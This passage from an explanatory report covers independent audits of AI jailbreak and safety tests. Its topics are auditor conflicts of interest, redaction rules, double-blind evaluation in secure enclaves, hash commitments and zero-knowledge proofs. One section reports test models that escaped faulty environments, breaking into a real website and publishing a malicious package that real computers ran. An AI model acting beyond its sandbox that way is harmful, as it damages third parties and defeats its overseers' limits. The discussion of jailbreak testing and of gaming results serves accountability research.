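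METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But the companies still give it access to their models and let it use them for free. To its credit, METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship", according to NPR, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because a company can still punish a critical auditor by not inviting it back.

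Accenture's position is more awkward because it already has a separate partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release on the embedded evaluators addressed this. A harsh opinion from Accenture could make Anthropic's products harder for it to sell. For much the same reason, US rules bar auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

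Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so no company would pay its own auditor directly. The Frontier Model Forum would help to start the fund, but its members are the companies being audited, and they could still favour auditors who were lenient with the whole industry. A fund run by outsiders, or financed by a compulsory levy, would be more independent but harder to set up.

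Because companies control access, they can also influence whether an audit happens. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", and for now each company decides when that is.

### What an auditor may publish

A company can influence an auditor's opinion by limiting what the auditor may say. METR used to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. It got better terms in a 2026 pilot that assessed risks across several companies, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* warns that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without explanation before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

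The right to leave silently is the more worrying of these terms. A company that saw its results going badly could have withdrawn, and readers would see a report on only the companies that stayed. Developers create a similar problem when they test many private versions and publish only the best score. Naming the participants at the start would largely solve the problem of silent withdrawals, because readers could see that a company had left even if it gave no reason.

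Unmarked redactions are easier to defend, since a report on several companies contains many small details and a note on each would be tedious. But readers have to trust METR's view of which cuts matter. Anthropic's 2025 report gave readers more information by marking every cut.

For most audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor certifies as fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. For a jailbreak test, the summary should include the auditor's corrected ASR, even if the company disagrees with it. If the bookshop could publish its 9% and show the auditor's 12.5% only to its board, the audit would make a misleading figure look more trustworthy.

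### Finding people who can do the work

An auditor of a jailbreak test has to recognise a strong attack, judge whether an answer about a pathogen or an explosive would really help someone, and know how large a sample to check. Few people can do all three. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

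People with the skills to audit AI companies often have ties to them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, said that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Brundage and colleagues, who add that many experts own shares in AI companies, would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading an audit but let them do narrow technical jobs if they disclose the stake. They would also train academics, who are numerous and mostly have fewer ties.

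A lead auditor could divide the work among specialists. A chemist might grade 40 answers about explosives without knowing which company's model wrote them, while a statistician checks the totals without reading a prompt. This would require fewer all-round experts and limit how much secret material each person sees. Somebody still has to be responsible for the whole audit, or each specialist may assume that someone else checked the part that went wrong.

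Legal risk could further shrink the pool of auditors. A company whose share price fell after an unfavorable audit might sue the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues worry that this threat would lead auditors to turn down the most dangerous systems. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as this doesn't leave the victims of a harmful system with nobody to sue.

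### When the auditor makes the mistake

In 2026, faults in outside evaluators' test environments caused real intrusions. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, built an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. According to a column in SC Media, an invented target in a test of an OpenAI model had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise.

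Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems from a third-party environment. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. In one case the model had published a malicious software package on a public site, and real computers downloaded and ran it. Irregular later said its customers' disclosures all traced to one fault in one test scenario. It fixed the fault, notified those affected and described further work on its records and checks.

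The episode involved only three of 141,000 runs, but it matters for audits in two ways. First, a test can give the wrong score if the environment differs from its description. A model that is meant to work offline might look up an answer, or fail a task because it was attacking the wrong computer. Second, companies that use the same evaluator are exposed to the same mistakes. If two developers each publish a reassuring opinion from the same auditor, a single fault could make both wrong, so the second opinion adds less assurance than it seems to.

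The SC Media column proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment, its real network settings, and the model and safeguards under test. An evaluator that later found a fault, even during another customer's test, would have to tell everyone whose runs had used the faulty setup. The column is about hacking tests, but the same records would help with jailbreak tests. If a judge had misread every response in Portuguese, for example, the auditor could list the affected results within hours and correct her opinion.

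Auditors can also leak. An organisation that holds several companies' secret prompts is an attractive target, and in August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To reduce the danger, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers the company provides. This protects the prompts but lets the company see what the auditors are looking at. If auditors bring their own private prompts, Brundage and colleagues want the company to promise not to read, keep or train on them without the auditors' consent.

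### Which safeguards exist

Most of the proposed safeguards are still only proposals, and the ones in use are voluntary.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of access, time, funding and limits on publication | A rushed or restricted audit that looks thorough | In use by evaluators that have adopted AEF-1 |
| An auditor's statement on whether redactions are fair | Cuts that hide embarrassment | Used in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic; no general rule |
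| Publication of earlier versions of the opinion | Pressure to soften criticism | Used by METR in 2026 |
| Money that doesn't come from the audited company | Fear of losing a client | METR takes no fees; a common fund is only a proposal |
| Limits on moving between auditor and company | Loyalty to past or future employers | Standard in finance; proposed for AI |
| Run records and a duty to report faults | Errors in the auditor's own tools | Proposed |
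| Accreditation and an oversight body | Incompetent or compliant auditors | Proposed |
| Legal protection for honest auditors | Lawsuits over bad results | Proposed |

The oversight body would be the most powerful of these. Brundage and colleagues model it on the board the United States created to inspect financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, withdraw accreditation from bad auditors and check audits, perhaps by having a second team repeat one with the same access. A body with legal powers could take years to create, and by then the methods it was designed to inspect might have changed.

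A company doesn't have to wait for one before asking for a second opinion. The bookshop could give another auditor the 60 responses that its first auditor regraded. If one auditor finds three missed failures and the other finds nine, the rubric probably leaves too much to the grader's judgement, and the bookshop can report the disagreement without releasing any prompts.

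## Testing without either side revealing its secrets

Even an auditor everyone trusts has to run the secret prompts on a private model somewhere. If she sends them to the developer's servers, the developer can log them. If the developer gives her a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), she could lose or leak a product that was very expensive to build. In the bookshop's case, either the auditor shows the shop her 200 prompts or the shop gives her its chatbot.

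Developers and evaluators have mostly relied on contracts. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) accept that contracts and promises not to log have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential, but an evaluator still has to trust that none will slip into the developer's training data. Some evaluators work directly with a leading model's weights, usually because they have close ties to its developer, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who received a copy of the weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

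A double-blind evaluation avoids this choice. The developer never sees the prompts and the evaluator never sees the weights, because both go into a part of a computer that neither side can look inside.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. A cloud company that rents out an ordinary computer could in theory read a customer's data, or run a different program and send back invented results. An enclave guards against both:

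1. **Signing key.** The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. **Encrypted memory.** Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.
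3. **Measurement.** As each layer of software loads, the layer below computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
4. **Remote attestation.** The chip signs a report listing these hashes and sends it to the user.
5. **Checking.** The user compares the hashes with the ones she expects and sends her data only if they all match. Her request includes a random number that the report must repeat, so nobody can fool her with an old report.

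A matching hash shows that the software is the expected version but not that it is safe. The chip will sign a report on any program, including one that sends every prompt to the developer. Users therefore need reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file and the same hash. An expert can then read the code, compile it and confirm that the enclave is running it. If someone has substituted another program, a single honest person can expose the substitution by publishing the mismatch.

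Users still have to trust the chip maker, whose lowest layers of software are secret. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to read the data. Their argument assumes that the hardware works as intended, which it sometimes doesn't. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several known kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. The signed report shows which version of the chip's software is running, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from flaws that only an attacker knows about.

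### From agreement to result

An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company. A double-blind test also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, an open-source software library from the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and any grading code.
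2. One of them rents an enclave. The host can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side requests a signed report on the enclave's software and checks it.
4. If necessary, each side shares a mock version of its material, so that the other can write code that will fit the real one.
5. Each side uploads its real material, with any secret parts of its code blacked out for the other side.
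6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both sides, as they agreed.

The evaluator can approve code with parts blacked out because the software checks that those parts use only functions on an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so she knows the hidden code can't send her prompts to the developer or anyone else, even though she doesn't learn what it calculates.

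The last step matters most to the public, because the developer can hide a bad result if no one else receives it. The two sides should therefore announce the test before they run it and say who will publish the outcome.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of an earlier version with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret prompts. The test ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, using one Nvidia H100, a graphics chip designed for AI.

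Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total, was spent waiting for the machines. People spent the rest making decisions about a tiny test of public material. Participants wanted something as simple as the padlock web browsers show for a secure connection, so that they wouldn't have to study the technical details each time.

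The trial also let the researcher see the model's full design, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a company's secret model. Approved lists for hidden code are a later attempt to solve this problem.

### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had put a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, through the procedure. Two outside bodies tested the model.

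AVERI went first, with prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Their suppliers had worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even with the working groups that wrote the grading criteria. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used a private set of prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

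The AILuminate test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, alongside an Intel processor that encrypted the rest of the memory. Google sent the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted its prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses in either test.

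This was an advance on 2024 because both sides had something to lose. Google's lawyers and security staff had to agree to put a commercial model in the enclave, and MLCommons had to use up some of its reserve prompts. It also suggests the method could work for a secret jailbreak set, because although AILuminate is not a jailbreak test, a fixed list of adversarial prompts could go through the same seven steps.

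A test in which the attacker adapts would be harder to arrange. A human attacker would have to read each response before writing the next prompt, and the two sides would have to agree in advance on how much information she could take out of the enclave. An automated attacker could run entirely inside the enclave, but the developer would have to approve the attack program without seeing its most important parts.

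The public still learned little about how safe the model is. The technical paper, Google's announcement and OpenMined's post give no failure rates. The paper also doesn't state how many prompts AVERI used, and it refers to version 1.0 of the benchmark and version 1.4 of the grading criteria without explaining whether they match. OpenMined refers readers to posts by AVERI and MLCommons for more detail.

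The omission is understandable in a pilot designed to test the method, but it shows that a double-blind test can satisfy both participants and still give outsiders no result to check.

### How much the pilot relied on Google

The promise that nobody can read the prompts depends on the cloud company not colluding with the chip maker. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge required more trust in Google. An evaluator who doubted Google's promise not to log her prompts might not be convinced by this arrangement. Renting the enclave from a rival cloud company would be more convincing, although the evaluator would then have to trust the rival.

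AVERI also couldn't inspect some of the code, which wasn't limited to the approved list either. Gemini normally runs on some of Google's proprietary software, and replacing all of it with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work. Google told AVERI about the uninspected code, and AVERI accepted it.

The enclave's operating system raised a similar problem. Google publishes the system's source code and the hashes users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can compile an identical copy. Users can confirm that the enclave is running the version Google approved, but they have to trust that this version matches the public code.

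Fifteen of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. The lead author lists both Google and OpenMined, whose software the pilot used, and the other authors come from organisations that took part. These ties don't make the account wrong, and the paper discloses the technical gaps. The evidence would be stronger if an independent security team tried to extract the prompts and failed.

Even with these gaps, AVERI's prompts were safer than if it had sent them through Google's ordinary service, which receives prompts in readable form. Accidental logging is probably more common than plots to break into an enclave, and the pilot's safeguards work well against accidents.

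### Larger models and other kinds of access

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave at under 5%, but the figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip. They identify legal agreements and code review as the bigger obstacle, as in 2024.

Model size is another obstacle. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 chips for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues say leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, and they plan to extend the method to clusters of chips. The report on the 2024 trial warned that clusters create new risks, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works.

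Some auditors also want to look inside a model, not just read its responses. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a design by the think tank Pour Demain that lets auditors record or alter a model's internal activity during a test without receiving the weights. In a demonstration with a tool from the UK institute, Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33–38%, so inspecting a model is likely to take more resources than running prompts on it.

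PySyft can give outsiders access to training data as well. In a project by OpenMined and EleutherAI, a research group, a third party used the library to investigate a language model's non-public training data. A tester could similarly search a developer's training data for her own prompts. This would check for contamination more directly than comparing scores on old and new prompts, but the developer would have to agree and include all its data.

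The two sides could also give everything to a host they both trust. NIST's programme for testing models on unseen data works this way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, owners of datasets can contribute them and learn how leading models perform. NIST will start with models that handle images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. This arrangement is easier to understand than an enclave, but NIST has to protect both sides' secrets. It also might not publish awkward findings, just as it never published the report on its October 2024 exercise.

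### Checking that customers get the tested model

A perfect double-blind test would still leave customers wondering whether they were using the model that passed. Schnabl and colleagues designed a system that addresses this in three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer compresses it there. The enclave signs a statement that the small version came from the large one.
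2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor load the model, prompts and grading code into an enclave, which calculates one overall score. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of everything used, and publishes it in a public log.
3. **Use.** The chatbot that customers use also runs in an enclave. Each reply comes with a signed statement that it came from the model with that score.

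A customer who got a murderer's name from the bookshop's chatbot could use the signed reply to prove that the audited version had failed. No earlier method gives a member of the public this kind of evidence. But this method requires the company to run its service in enclaves permanently, a much bigger commitment than a one-day test.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary computers. One benchmark, ToxicChat, measured how often the model produced toxic text.

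| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 2.4% |
| Compressed model without an enclave, ordinary processor | 2.04 | $2.61 | 2.0% |
| Full model without an enclave, graphics chip | 202 | $0.12 | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of the graphics chip, but at these prices it is about 48 times. The 21.7 figure compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor that has no enclave.

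The enclave's slowness matters more than its cost. Running 12,000 prompts with 200-token responses would take about 15 days and cost about $140 in the enclave, compared with just over three hours and about $3 on the graphics chip. An AI company could easily afford $140, but many evaluators get less than 15 days before a release.

Enclaves on graphics chips should be much faster. Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system to have an overhead of perhaps five times, while Nvidia's figure is under 5%. The actual overhead for a large safety test probably depends on details that neither estimate accounts for.

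Compression also makes the audit weaker evidence about the product, because a signed statement that the compressed model came from the full one doesn't show that they behave alike. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full one. Their rates of toxic text were close, but a few failures in 500 responses can't show that compression leaves safeguards intact.

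Users who don't want to trust a single chip maker could ask for the same audit on several makers' hardware. An attacker would then have to break every system to fake the result, but only one to steal the prompts. For a set of dangerous jailbreaks, a single well-tested system may therefore be the better choice.

### Committing to a record before anyone checks it

A tester who can't use an enclave can still use hash commitments to prove that she hasn't changed her records. Suppose she has run 1,000 prompts and recorded each prompt, response and verdict. The check would work like this:

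1. She adds a long random string to each record and calculates the record's hash.
2. She publishes the list of 1,000 hashes.
3. An auditor picks 50 records at random.
4. The tester gives him those 50 records, with their random strings.
5. He recalculates the hashes, compares them with the published list and regrades the responses.

The random strings stop outsiders from guessing a record and confirming the guess by calculating its hash. Each record needs its own hash because the auditor would have to see the whole file to check a single hash of it. He must also choose the 50 records after the tester publishes the list, or she could make sure those 50 were accurate. If they took the numbers from the next day's lottery results, outsiders could see that neither of them had influenced the choice.

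Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 records, or 5%, are false. The chance that the first one he opens is accurate is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 949 in 999, and so on. The chance that all 50 are accurate is

950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 901/951 ≈ 0.07

The auditor therefore has about a 93% chance of opening at least one false record. He is less likely to catch a tester who falsifies fewer records. A tester whose system failed 50 times could relabel 30 of the failures as passes, which would cut the reported attack success rate from 5% to 2%. The auditor would miss all 30 about one time in five. If only 10 records were false, he would have a 40% chance of finding one, and would need to open about 260 records to raise that to 95%.

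The hashes prove only that nobody changed the records after the tester published the list. The auditor can spot a wrong verdict by reading the response, but an invented response might look normal. To detect one, the auditor would have to rerun the prompt on the same version of the model, and even then the new response might differ from a genuine original because chatbots vary their answers.

Committing to the prompts before the test also prevents anyone from secretly deleting some of them later. The bookshop that deleted 60 of its 260 prompts, for example, could not have hidden this if it had first published a hash of each one. A determined cheat could still commit to ten test sets and report only the best score. A public log that names everyone who makes a commitment would make this harder to hide.

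Hash commitments cost almost nothing and need no special hardware, so small research teams can use them. But the auditor has to see some of the prompts, and the public has to trust the auditor's account of them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she would have about a one in a million chance of being right every time. Her answers convince him that the colours differ, but he never learns which ball is which colour.

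The same idea can apply to a safety test. The developer would commit to its weights and the tester to her prompts. A proof would then show that this model, run on these prompts and graded by this program, failed 18 times out of 200. Readers could check the proof without seeing the weights or the prompts, or having to trust a chip maker or an auditor.

Such proofs are difficult because they require so much calculation. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token it produces, and the proof has to cover all of them. In 2024, South and co-authors published a system that generates such proofs for the outputs of machine-learning models. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, which was about 100 times slower than a graphics chip.

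Whoever produces the proof also normally needs both the weights and the prompts, so a proof on its own hides them from the public but not from the party that creates it. The developer and the tester would still need an enclave, or another way to compute jointly without sharing data. OpenMined takes a mixed approach. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves among the technologies that OpenMined's tools draw on.

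For now, zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for simple claims about a test than for complex ones. A tester could use one to show that her list of 200 committed verdicts contains exactly 18 failures, without revealing which prompts failed. This takes only a little arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that the verdicts are right.

### Whether it was a good test

All these methods can prove that a particular test took place or that its records are unchanged, but not that the test was worth running. In Schnabl and colleagues' own experiment, for example, the prompts came from ToxicChat, where only 1.78% are jailbreak attempts, or about nine in 500. The enclave would sign the resulting score of 2.4% in the same way if all 500 prompts were jailbreaks, so a customer who saw only the signature and the score could not tell the difference.

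The table shows which faults in a test each method would reveal or prevent.

| Fault | Hash commitment with 50 records opened | Double-blind test | Signed audit with signed replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer logs the prompts and trains on them | No help | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| The tester deletes unwelcome results | Reveals it, if she committed before the test | No help | Prevents it within a run; a public log can reveal discarded runs |
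| Customers get a different model | No help | No help | Reveals it |
| The judge gives wrong verdicts | The auditor may notice | No help | No help |
| The prompts are weak or irrelevant | The auditor may notice | No help | No help |

Only the column with a human reader offers any protection against the last two faults, and that protection depends on the reader's skill. A double-blind test could make the problem worse. A developer that can see the prompts has a reason to complain about bad ones, such as a request that no policy forbids, but in an enclave it sees only the score. The evaluator could replace this check by asking an independent expert to review the prompts before the test and publishing the hash of the version the expert approved.

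Even well-chosen prompts have limits. MLCommons warns that a good AILuminate result doesn't mean a model is safe, partly because experts wrote all the prompts and real users may ask for different things. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test. Testing in an enclave can also leave out safeguards against jailbreaks, because many of them are filters that run separately from the model, and the test covers them only if the developer loads them into the enclave too.

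Keeping the prompts from the developer also makes the weaknesses harder to fix. After a double-blind test of the bookshop's chatbot, the shop would know that 18 prompts had worked but not which ones. The tester could hand over those 18 after publishing the score, but she would then need 18 new prompts of similar strength for the next test. If she reused only the other 182, which the chatbot had already resisted, the next ASR would be close to zero even if the shop had changed nothing.
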